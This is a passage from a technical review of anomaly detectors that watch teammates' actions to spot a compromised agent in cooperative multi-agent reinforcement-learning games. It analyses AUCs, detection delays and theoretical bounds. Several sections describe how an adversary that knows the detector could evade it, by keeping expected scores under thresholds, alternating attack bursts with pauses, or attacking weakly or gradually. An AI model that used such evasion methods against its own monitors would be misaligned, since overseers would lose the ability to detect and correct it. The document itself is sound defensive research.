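They ran 500 episodes for each attack and 500 without an attack. The table lists the damage and the AUC of three detectors. The first, which they propose, is the Gaussian predictor with CUSUM. The second uses the same predictor but averages the scores over a window. The third divides each action dimension into three intervals and then applies the 2023 detector, which also averages over a window. "Share of maximum loss" is the reward lost as a percentage of the loss under the reward-minimising attack.

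| Game | Attack | Team reward | Share of maximum loss | Gaussian, CUSUM | Gaussian, window | Discrete, window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker | Reward-minimising | −107.6 | 100% | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.972 |
| Multiwalker | Random | −75.6 | 66% | 0.995 | 0.68 | 0.855 |
| Multiwalker | Gradient | −42.7 | 32% | 0.674 | 0.70 | 0.566 |
| Tag | Reward-minimising | 64.9 | 100% | 0.993 | 0.97 | 0.948 |
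| Tag | Random | 68.1 | 91% | 0.843 | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| Tag | Gradient | 90.4 | 31% | 0.653 | 0.57 | 0.858 |
| World Comm | Reward-minimising | 26.7 | 100% | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.821 |
| World Comm | Random | 30.4 | 66% | 0.677 | 0.55 | 0.713 |
| World Comm | Gradient | 34.7 | 27% | 0.884 | 0.87 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball | Reward-minimising | 83.1 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.758 |
| Pistonball | Random | 202.1 | 18% | 0.997 | 0.83 | 0.970 |
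| Pistonball | Gradient | 215.1 | 9% | 0.581 | 0.61 | 0.554 |

The proposed detector has an AUC above 0.99 in every game against the reward-minimising attack, which does the most damage. This is the strongest result in the study.

With 500 episodes of each kind, chance alone can shift an AUC of 0.68 by about 0.03 in either direction. Kazari and colleagues report no repeats with separately trained teams, but their experiment with shared predictor networks gives a rough idea of how much retraining matters. In that experiment, the AUC for random actions changed from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag and from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm.

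### Do only harmless attacks escape?

The table does not support a claim as broad as Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that an attack can stay even partly undetected only if it has very little effect on the team.

Random actions in Tag reduce the team's reward from 101.8 to 68.1, a loss of one third. That is about what the team might lose if one of its three predators left the game, and it is 91 percent of the loss caused by the trained adversary. Yet the detection AUC is only 0.843. Kazari and colleagues mention the impact of random actions in Tag elsewhere in the same paper.

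In World Comm, random actions reduce the reward from 37.6 to 30.4. The paper calls this loss negligible, but it is a 19 percent drop and two thirds of the worst loss in that game. The AUC is 0.677. The gradient attack in Multiwalker has about the same AUC and reduces the team's reward by 30 points, nearly a third of the worst loss there.

They attribute the low figures to the victim's normal policy closely resembling the attack. This is plausible for the gradient attack in Pistonball, which reduces the reward by only 6 percent. It doesn't fit random actions in Tag, because replacing a nearly random policy with a random one would reduce the team's reward only slightly. More likely, the victim's policy is far from random but its teammates cannot predict it well, so their predictions are wide enough to include random actions.

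In World Comm, the predictions are so wide because the victim's teammates have to predict its actions while knowing little of what it is responding to. The victim must be the leader, since the theoretical mean score of −4.5 corresponds to nine action dimensions. The leader can always see every agent, while its teammates lose sight of agents that hide in the forests.

In World Comm, the team loses 2.9 points under the gradient attack and 7.2 under random actions, but the gradient attack is much easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.884. The normality score measures only how far an action lies from the prediction, so it is sensitive to harm only where harmful actions are also surprising.

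In each of the four games, the most damaging of these three attacks is also the easiest to detect, so a narrower version of the claim holds.

### What CUSUM adds and what the Gaussian adds

Kazari and colleagues report that their detector outperforms the discrete one in most cases. Against these three attacks, it has the higher AUC in eight of the twelve rows. The discrete detector has the higher AUC in the other four, which are the random and gradient attacks in Tag and World Comm.

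The proposed detector differs from the discrete detector in both its predictor and how it accumulates scores. The middle column shows the Gaussian predictor with a window, which separates the two effects. Against the reward-minimising attack, this combination scores at least 0.97 in all four games, while the discrete detector scores as low as 0.758. The improvement against this attack comes from the Gaussian predictor, and replacing the window with CUSUM adds little.

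Against random actions, the Gaussian predictor with a window does worse than the discrete detector in all four games. CUSUM raises the predictor's AUC from 0.68 to 0.995 in Multiwalker and from 0.83 to 0.997 in Pistonball, so the proposed detector's advantage over the discrete detector in those two games comes entirely from CUSUM.

A windowed average may do badly here because, until the window fills, it covers only the steps so far, and an average of one or two scores varies a lot. With four action dimensions and an exact Gaussian, a single normal score falls below −6.6 with probability 1 percent. If false alarms are allowed in 1 percent of episodes, the first step alone therefore requires a threshold of −6.6 or lower. If a victim's actions have twice the normal squared distance, its score averages −4, so the running average will usually settle well above the threshold. A CUSUM with an allowance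 of 0.5 gains about 0.91 per step from the same victim. For false alarms in 1 percent of 200-step episodes, its threshold would be about 11.5, which it reaches after roughly 13 steps. The windowed detector could avoid the problem by raising no alarms until its window is full, but this would add a delay. Kazari and colleagues don't give the window length used in this comparison, so a better length might also narrow the gap.

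The comparison also leaves out a natural candidate, the discrete predictor combined with a CUSUM on scores corrected for their expected value. This detector might do well in Tag, where the discrete predictor already leads against two of the three attacks. It would be less practical in World Comm, where the network needs thousands of outputs. Kazari and colleagues note that so many outputs require much larger hidden layers to train well, which may partly explain the discrete detector's low scores there.

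### Simpler predictors and observation tracking

A Gaussian with independent components takes less computation because the network doesn't have to predict correlations between action dimensions. Kazari and colleagues tested this version, along with predictors based on the Beta and Dirichlet distributions, against random actions.

| Game | Gaussian with correlations | Gaussian, independent components | Beta | Dirichlet |
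| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Tag | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| World Comm | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the detector ignores correlations between action dimensions, it hardly does better than chance in Tag and World Comm. A random attack samples each dimension separately, which breaks the usual relation between them even when each dimension looks normal on its own. A predictor that ignores this relation can't detect the attack in those cases.

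The Beta and Dirichlet versions use the windowed average, so they should be compared with the full Gaussian that also uses a window. In World Comm, the windowed Gaussian scores only 0.55 against their 0.50, a gap too small to show much about the choice of distribution. In Tag, it scores 0.80 against 0.50, a real advantage for the Gaussian.

Another baseline doesn't use other agents' actions. Kazari and colleagues adapted a single-agent method so that each agent checks whether its own observations look normal. The method groups normal observations by the action they led to, fits a Gaussian to each group, and measures how far a new observation lies from the nearest group. This could work in principle, because a corrupted teammate changes what the other agents observe. Its AUC against the reward-minimising attack was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag, and against the other two attacks it was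 0.5, which is chance level. The method also couldn't have identified the victim. Part of its weakness may come from comparing each observation with a threshold separately, without accumulating evidence, but CUSUM would have to raise its AUC enormously to match the 0.99 achieved by watching actions.

With two victims instead of one, the proposed detector scored 0.998 in Multiwalker and 0.997 in Pistonball against the reward-minimising attack, and 0.997 and 0.983 against random actions. These are the two games where it had already detected both attacks almost perfectly with one victim. Kazari and colleagues did not report two-victim results for Tag, World Comm or the gradient attack, where the detector was more likely to fail.

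### How the allowance affects the results

In every game, Kazari and colleagues tried three values of the allowance, the constant subtracted at each step of the CUSUM. They used the middle value for their main results. The AUCs below are in the same order as the allowances.

| Game | Allowances | Reward-minimising | Random | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.79, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.85, 0.99, 0.55 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.68 |
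| Tag | 0, 0.75, 1.5 | 0.96, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.65, 0.64 |
| World Comm | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.56, 0.67, 0.63 | 0.81, 0.88, 0.78 |
| Pistonball | 0, 0.05, 0.4 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.56, 0.58, 0.52 |

The choice of allowance has little effect in Tag but a large one in Multiwalker, where episodes are long. With no allowance, the sum has no downward drift in normal play. Over 200 steps, a sum of independent standardised scores typically wanders by about √200 ≈ 14, so the threshold has to be higher than that. This probably explains why even the reward-minimising attack has an AUC of only 0.79 in Multiwalker.

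An allowance of 1 fails for a different reason. In four dimensions, the sum tends to rise only if the average squared distance exceeds 6.8, compared with 5.4 for an allowance of 0.5 and a normal average of 4. Random actions in Multiwalker may produce an average between 5.4 and 6.8. That alone would not lower the AUC to 0.55, because if the Gaussian were exact, normal sums would stay very low with so large an allowance, and even a modest disturbance would stand out. The AUC may be this low because normal play contains occasional very large prediction errors, which produce high peaks whatever the allowance is. Kazari and colleagues report a check on average scores, but it would not reveal such errors.

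They describe the allowance as a tunable parameter and give no rule for choosing it, although for random actions in Multiwalker a bad choice reduces detection from near-perfect to almost none. In ten of the twelve combinations in the table, the value they used is the best of the three or tied for best, and in the other two it is within 0.02 of the best. They may have chosen well in advance, but if they chose by comparing AUCs on these same attacks, the main results are somewhat too favourable, and a designer who has only recordings of normal play could not choose the same way. Such a designer could instead set the allowance for the weakest attack worth detecting, which would not need any attack data.

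### What an AUC hides

An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that no team would use. A team might tolerate false alarms in 1 percent of episodes but is unlikely to tolerate them in 30 percent. The left edge of the ROC curve, where false alarms are rare, shows what share of attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable threshold.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when the false positive rate is low. If the peak scores of normal and attacked episodes both have normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches 50 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Under the same conditions, an AUC of 0.995 corresponds to catching 91 percent, the 0.843 for random actions in Tag to 18 percent, and the 0.677 in World Comm to 5 percent.

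An AUC of 0.95 could also come from a much better detector. This would happen if 90 percent of attacked episodes had higher peaks than every normal episode and the other 10 percent were indistinguishable from normal play. The detector would then catch 90 percent of attacks at the same false positive rate. The full curves that Kazari and colleagues plot are therefore more useful to a designer than the AUCs in their tables.

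Episode length can also distort the comparison, because a longer episode gives the sum more chances to reach a high peak. If an attack makes a StarCraft team lose sooner, attacked episodes are shorter than normal ones, and the AUC understates how well the detector performs at any given step. An attack that prolongs the game has the opposite effect. Reporting the average length of attacked and normal episodes would show how much this matters.

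The main weakness of the AUC is that it ignores time. In Multiwalker, an alarm at step 200 counts as much as one at step 2, although the walkers may have dropped the package long before. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a single-agent game where a spacecraft has to land. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.874, predicts the next state and scores the error. It was also the slowest, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. A detector based on simple statistics of recent observations had an average AUC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps.

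The slow detector was delayed by its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues had set to the highest score in held-out normal data. Its scores under a fault were usually higher than normal scores at the same step, which is enough for a high AUC, but they rarely exceeded the threshold. When the fault made the craft respond too strongly to its controls, this detector had an AUC of 0.927 but needed 297 steps to detect the fault.

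### Two definitions of delay

Kazari and colleagues report an average time to detection in both their 2023 and 2025 studies. In 2023, they counted a missed attack as if the alarm had come at the end of the episode, but in 2025 they left missed attacks out of the average.

The 2023 and 2025 definitions can give very different delays. Suppose a detector catches 20 percent of attacks in a 25-step game, after 5 steps on average. The delay is 5 steps by the 2025 definition and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21 steps by the 2023 definition.

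Leaving missed attacks out of the average delay can even make a detector look faster when it has become slower. Suppose the detector raises the alarm after 2 steps for half the attacks and after 13 for the other half, so the average delay is 7.5 steps. Doubling the threshold increases the two delays to about 4 and 26 steps. The game ends after 25 steps, so the detector now misses the second half of the attacks, and the reported delay falls to 4. For this reason, *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which tests CUSUM on robots that pool their measurements, reports both delay and recall, the share of changes detected.

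The 2023 definition also has a drawback, because the average delay depends on the length of the game as well as the detector's speed. If a detector misses 5 percent of attacks, the misses add 1.25 steps to the average in a 25-step game and 7.5 steps in a 150-step game.

With these caveats, the reported delays are short. In the ten-unit StarCraft battle of 2023, the average delay against the action and observation attacks, including misses, was below 10 steps at a false positive rate close to zero. When the attack began at a random step in the first half of the episode, the average delay was around 20 steps or less. Averaging over the whole episode reacts slowly to a late attack, but shorter windows made detection slower because they required a very low threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1 percent.

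In the 2025 experiments, the detector raised the alarm in fewer than five steps against all the impactful attacks, and immediately in Multiwalker, at a very low false positive rate. Leaving missed attacks out of the average delay probably makes little difference for the reward-minimising attack, because with an AUC above 0.99 there cannot be many. For random actions in Tag or World Comm, most attacks might go undetected at a strict threshold, so the average would cover only those that were easy to detect.

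Both studies report the average delay against the share of normal episodes with a false alarm. Neither reports the worst-case delay for a given mean time to false alarm, which is the measure used in the theory. Dán (2025), one of the researchers behind both detectors, states the problem in those terms in the talk slides *From Pixels to Policies*, using Pollak's criterion.

The false-alarm rates are easy to convert with the exponential approximation given earlier, but the delays are not. The 2023 experiments with random starting steps come closest to measuring the worst-case delay, but they average over starting steps. For independent scores, an attack from the first step would be the worst case for CUSUM. In a game, the worst moment could be any phase in which the victim's actions are hard to predict. To find it, a researcher could use the existing simulations to start the attack at each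 step in turn, continue until the alarm or the end of the episode, and report the largest average delay along with the share of misses.

### Other detectors and missing replications

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of either study and no other detector that monitors teammates' actions in the same games. Kazari and colleagues have published the code for both studies.

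The closest experiment on a cooperative team monitors rewards instead of actions. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained a speaker agent that knows the goal and a listener agent that has to reach it. After 20,000 episodes, they changed either the landmark colours or the reward function. Their detector smooths the total reward per episode, measures how much the smoothed value changes, and tests whether the recent changes have a different distribution from earlier ones.

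The detector took about 251 episodes to detect the new reward function and 262 to detect the new colours, averaged over three training runs each. At 25 steps per episode, each delay was more than 6,000 steps. In the 20,000 episodes before the change, the detector raised about 11 false alarms in one scenario and 8 in the other, or one every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes. The delays are much shorter than the intervals between false alarms, so the detector was responding to the change.

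Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also tested a simpler version without the middle stage, which they describe as faster but less stable. Its detection delays were 104 and 52 episodes, but it raised about 300 alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes, and about as many afterwards. At that rate, an alarm would have come within such a delay even without a change, so these delays are not evidence that the simpler version detected anything. This is the clearest example of why a delay should always be reported with the time between false alarms.

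The experiment tested changes to the task during training, not attacks, and a team's reward cannot be used to identify the member at fault. Still, it suggests that changes take longer to detect from rewards than from actions, at least while the agents are still learning and their rewards vary for many other reasons.

Most other recent detectors are for single agents. *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) describes a method that clusters an agent's normal transitions and looks for abrupt departures from them, tested on four small control tasks. *DEEDEE* (2025) reports only AUCs, for two simulated robot arms and a balancing pole. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a detector that runs CUSUM on anomaly scores and sets the threshold on held-out normal data to reach a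 chosen false positive rate, as recommended above for teams. All three look for changes in how the environment responds to the agent. A teammate could use such a method on its own observations, but it may not work well, because observation tracking performed poorly in Multiwalker and Tag.

The CUSUM detector that Mittag and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 0.495, no better than chance, because the general measure of deviation it accumulated did not separate faulty from normal behaviour. The fault in their benchmark that most resembles a takeover is a stuck actuator, which repeats an old action instead of the one the agent chose. A detector that estimates how common each state is in normal play had the best AUC for this fault, 0.919.

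*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which studies how to detect the moment a language model begins to make things up, also suggests that the quality of the score matters. At the same false-alarm rate, a trained recurrent network was two to three times as fast as a standard CUSUM, and most of the gain came from scoring individual words better rather than accumulating the scores better. In the experiments by Kazari and colleagues, CUSUM made the larger difference against random actions and the Gaussian predictor did against the reward-minimising attack, so either accumulation or scoring can be the bottleneck.

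### From alarms to wins

A short detection delay is useful only if it saves the game. Kazari and colleagues don't report how much reward their teams lose before the alarm. Slides by Dán give a few later win rates. A team trained with MAPPO, a common algorithm, won no games. With detection and response it won 36 percent, about the same as the best of three alternative methods, which won 35 percent. An "oracle", presumably a team that learns at once which agent is compromised, won 75 percent.

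Dán gives no details of the game, the attack or the number of episodes, so the difference between 36 and 35 percent means nothing by itself. The gap to the oracle is more informative. If the oracle differs from the other team only in knowing about the attack immediately and without error, then late, missed or false alarms deprive the team of more than half of the wins possible with a perfect detector.

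## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to evade the detector, but a real adversary might try to. The code for both detectors is public, and an adversary who takes over an agent may be able to copy the networks and thresholds it uses to watch its teammates. Kazari and colleagues therefore tested a dynamic adversary, which knows the detection scheme and tries to do damage while looking normal. They reason that if a detector performs well against an adversary with perfect knowledge, it will also perform well against one that knows less. This holds if the adversary uses the best attack its knowledge allows, but in an experiment it has to learn its attack and may not find the best one.

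### The adversary's problem

In the 2023 version, the adversary knows every observer's predictions and thresholds. Let cᵢ(t) be the average normality score that observer i has computed for the victim by step t, and βᵢ the threshold below which i raises the alarm. The adversary wants the policy that minimises the team's expected discounted reward, subject to

E[cᵢ(t)] ≥ βᵢ for every observer i and every step t.

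Kazari and colleagues call an attack that meets this limit "expectedly undetectable". Across many episodes of such an attack, the mean of each observer's average score at any given step would be on the normal side of the threshold.

This problem is intractable because the limit at each step depends on the scores of earlier steps. They replace it with a relaxed problem that has only one limit per observer:

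(1 − ρ) Σ ρ^(t−1) E[zᵢ(t)] ≥ βᵢ,

where zᵢ(t) is the score of a single action and ρ is the discount factor. The left side is a weighted average of all the scores, with more weight on early steps.

### Why the relaxed problem bounds the damage

Suppose an attack meets the original limits. The first T steps divide into consecutive windows, plus a shorter piece at the start if T is not a multiple of the window length. The expected average over each piece is at least βᵢ, so the expected average over all T steps is at least βᵢ. The expected discounted average is a weighted average of these expected running averages, with weights (1 − ρ)²Tρ^(T−1) that add up to 1, so it is at least βᵢ too.

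Every expectedly undetectable attack therefore also satisfies the relaxed limit. The adversary in the relaxed problem can choose any of these attacks and possibly others, so its best attack does at least as much damage as any expectedly undetectable attack. If that best attack lowers the team's reward by 5 points, no expectedly undetectable attack lowers it by more.

The bound can be much higher than the damage such attacks can do. With a threshold of −1 and ρ = 0.99, an attack that scores −3 for ten steps and −0.5 afterwards breaks the original limit at the first step, but its discounted average is −0.74, so it satisfies the relaxed limit. In a 25-step game the relaxed limit is even looser, because the formula assumes an infinite game. If the missing steps count as zeros, the scores can average 4.5 times the threshold. Normalising by the total weight of the 25 steps removes this slack, and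 the proof still holds.

The 2025 paper doesn't give such a bound for CUSUM, but a similar argument does. The lower sum is never less than the total of its increments without resets. So if the lower sum's expected value never exceeds b, the discounted average of the standardised scores can be at most κ + (1 − ρ)b below normal, where κ is the allowance. With κ = 0.5, b = 10 and ρ = 0.99, the bound is 0.6 standard deviations.

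### Where the guarantee weakens

The bound requires the true optimum of the relaxed problem. A learned attack that meets the limit only shows that the optimum is at least as harmful as that attack, so the team may be unsafe even if the learned attack does little damage. Kazari and colleagues rely on other researchers' proof that the training method converges to the optimum if the learning algorithm finds good enough policies along the way. That condition is hard to verify for neural networks.

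The limit also applies to the expected score rather than the probability of an alarm. Suppose the predictor gives four actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at every step, and the threshold is −1. An uncorrupted teammate has an expected score of −0.58, so it is "expectedly undetectable". Yet in 30 percent of episodes its first action is one of the three less probable ones, which gives an average score of −1.95 and an immediate alarm.

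The opposite case is more dangerous. If an attack leaves the average score at −0.6 in 90 percent of episodes and lowers it to −6 in the rest, the expected score is −1.14. This attack breaks the limit, so the bound does not apply, but it could go undetected in nine episodes out of ten.

A limit on the score also does not account for the direction of a deviation. With four action dimensions, any action two predicted standard deviations from the mean has a score of −2, exactly the average in normal play. A victim that always deviated by this much in the same harmful direction would leave both CUSUM sums at zero. Another CUSUM on the rescaled deviations, which average zero in normal play, would detect this attack within about five steps.

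Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel of Markov Decision Processes*, define stealth without relying on a particular detector. They study a single agent whose actions an adversary replaces, while the monitor sees the states and the intended actions but not the executed ones. They measure detectability by the average KL divergence between the next-state distributions with and without the attack. This is the rate I in the bound log γ / I, so any method is slow to detect an attack with a small I.

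They also argue that limiting the size of a perturbation, as many attacks do, doesn't make it stealthy. In an environment without randomness, for example, even a tiny change to an action can lead to a state that the intended action could not have produced, and a monitor with a model of the environment would detect the change at once.

### Results for two dynamic attacks

In 2025, Kazari and colleagues adapted the adversary to CUSUM. The adversary is also penalised whenever an observer's score departs from the normal mean in either direction, and a weight determines how much this penalty counts relative to damage to the team. The table shows two attacks per game, with a higher weight for the "cautious" one. "Share of maximum loss" is again relative to the reward-minimising attack. Both AUC columns use the Gaussian predictor.

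| Game (reward without attack) | Attack | Team reward | Share of maximum loss | AUC, CUSUM | AUC, window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker (−12.7) | Bold | −96.9 | 89% | 0.929 | 0.96 |
| Multiwalker (−12.7) | Cautious | −89.6 | 81% | 0.954 | 0.89 |
| Tag (101.8) | Bold | 65.1 | 99% | 0.988 | 0.97 |
| Tag (101.8) | Cautious | 69.2 | 88% | 0.968 | 0.95 |
| World Comm (37.6) | Bold | 27.8 | 90% | 0.992 | 0.97 |
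| World Comm (37.6) | Cautious | 30.1 | 69% | 0.912 | 0.97 |
| Pistonball (228.6) | Bold | 95.5 | 91% | 0.907 | 0.90 |
| Pistonball (228.6) | Cautious | 139.3 | 61% | 0.876 | 0.81 |

In Tag, World Comm and Pistonball, the cautious attack does less damage and is harder to detect. In Multiwalker, it does less damage but is easier to detect with CUSUM. The difference in AUC is about two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although another training run might have produced a different attack. With the windowed detector, the cautious attack is the harder of the two to detect in Multiwalker. The cautious attack may cause small but persistent deviations, which CUSUM accumulates and a window averages out.

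Damaging attacks may escape detection even though the AUCs are high. The bold attack in Pistonball makes the team lose 133 of its 229 points, and the detector's AUC against it is 0.907. If peak scores followed the normal distributions assumed earlier, the detector would catch only about a third of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Kazari and colleagues report that, in most games, the detector takes almost as few steps on average to detect a dynamic attack as to detect the reward-minimising one, but this average leaves out the attacks it misses.

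The trained adversaries were also far from the worst case. Random actions were much harder to detect than the cautious attack, with an AUC of 0.843 instead of 0.968 in Tag and 0.677 instead of 0.912 in World Comm. They did slightly more damage than the cautious attack in Tag and almost as much in World Comm. An adversary that knew the detector could have acted at random, so either the training failed to find a better policy or the penalty was a poor measure of the risk of an alarm.

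### The exception in Level-Based Foraging

In 2023, Kazari and colleagues trained dynamic attacks with a range of weights and compared their damage with their detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. In Tag and both StarCraft battles, the attacks that were harder to detect generally did less damage. In Level-Based Foraging, however, one dynamic attack did as much damage as the reward-minimising attack, while the detector caught only about 20 percent of attacked episodes.

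The detector's AUC against the reward-minimising attack in that game was 0.979, so a designer who had tested only that attack would have missed the problem. This result is for the older detector, which averages scores over the whole episode. The 2025 experiments did not include foraging, so they do not show whether a CUSUM would have done better.

Kazari and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The agents' observations may be too weakly correlated for an observer to judge what its teammate should do, or the task may depend on such exact coordination that a small change in one agent's policy causes a large loss.

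A designer could check for weakly correlated observations using only recordings of normal play, by training three predictors of a teammate's actions. The first uses only how often the teammate takes each action, the second uses the observer's history, and the third uses the teammate's own history. Suppose their average log-probabilities on new episodes are −1.6, −1.4 and −0.1. The observer's history then provides only 0.2 of the 1.5 units of information that the teammate's own history provides, so an adversary has many ways to deviate that would look normal to the observer. The designer should repeat the comparison for each phase of the game, because an average could hide a phase in which the observer's history provides almost no information.

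Checking whether a team depends on exact coordination requires simulating interference. The designer can change a few of one agent's actions at different moments and compare the lost reward with the drop in the normality score. Suppose all agents must pick up food together, and the victim walks to the food normally but then fails to pick it up. If the predictor gave the pick-up a probability of 0.9 and the action taken 0.05, that step scores −2.9. If the other nine steps score zero, the ten-step average is −0.29. The victim then looks more normal than the normal teammate in the four-action example, who scored −0.58, even though the team has lost the food.

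The designer can find out which explanation applies to a known attack by giving the predictor the full state and running the detector again. If the detector now catches the attack, the observers lacked information, and sharing observations could help. If it still misses the attack, the team may need training to tolerate undetected corrupted actions, or a detector that gives more weight to actions with serious consequences.

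### Weak, intermittent and growing attacks

Neither study by Kazari and colleagues reports an attack that deliberately switches on and off or grows slowly. The 2023 experiments varied only the attack's starting step. One cautious attack in StarCraft was detected faster when it started later, because normality scores are highest at the beginning of an episode.

There are more theoretical results on attacks that are weak but constant. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, consider an adversary that knows the required mean time to false alarm, γ, and attacks more weakly when γ is larger. If the KL divergence shrinks as fast as 1/γ, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ, even though the observer runs the optimal CUSUM for that attack. The proof covers independent observations. *Quickest Change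 Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies the same kind of adversary for data that arrive continuously.

For normally distributed observations with variance 1, an attack that shifts the mean by 1 has a first-order delay of 18 steps at γ = 10,000. For a shift of 0.033, the formula of Ramtin and colleagues gives a delay of about 2,350 steps. If damage is proportional to the shift, the weaker attack does about four times as much total damage (77 units instead of 18). The largest possible total damage grows as √γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises that maximum tenfold.

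This result depends on how damage shrinks as the attack gets weaker. If a team's continuous actions are already close to optimal, a small shift may reduce reward only in proportion to the square of the shift, and hence to the KL divergence. The total damage then grows only as log γ. Short games also limit the harm per episode, since 2,350 steps are 94 episodes of 25 steps. But an observer that resets its score after every episode would never accumulate enough evidence to stop such an attack.

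An intermittent attacker pauses between bursts so that the CUSUM falls back towards zero during normal behaviour. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) derives a necessary condition for keeping the expected score below a chosen level h′: each burst must last at most h′/D(p₁‖p₀) steps, and each pause must last more than h′/D(p₀‖p₁) steps. As with expectedly undetectable attacks, the attacker controls the score only on average, so an alarm is still possible.

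In the four-action example, suppose the adversary alternates three steps of the blatant attack with four normal steps. At a threshold of 9.21, a random-walk calculation gives a mean time to alarm of about 80 steps. By then the adversary has controlled about 36 actions, compared with 8 if it attacks continuously. A CUSUM built for the stealthy attack would respond to the bursts as it would to one long, weak attack, and the first-order formula gives a detection time of about 38 steps. Running both CUSUMs is therefore a useful precaution. An adversary that can see the score and use it to time its pauses is harder to stop, as the repeated game showed.

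*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with a small modification, its single-agent detector still catches an adversary that attacks only a fraction of the time, with high probability, if the agent has enough of an information advantage over the adversary. The guarantee holds in the limit of a long detection period, so it does not establish how quickly the detector would catch the adversary in a short game.

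The usual delay theorems assume that evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so they do not directly cover a slowly growing attack. In the CUSUM with four action dimensions and an allowance of 0.5, the lower sum tends to rise only once the victim's average action has shifted by about 1.2 predicted standard deviations. If the shift grows by 0.01 standard deviations per step, it reaches that size after about 119 steps, and the expected increments alone would bring the sum to a threshold of 10 at about step 165. A 25-step game would end long before that, but its final shift would be only 0.25 standard deviations, which is harmful only if the task leaves almost no room for error.
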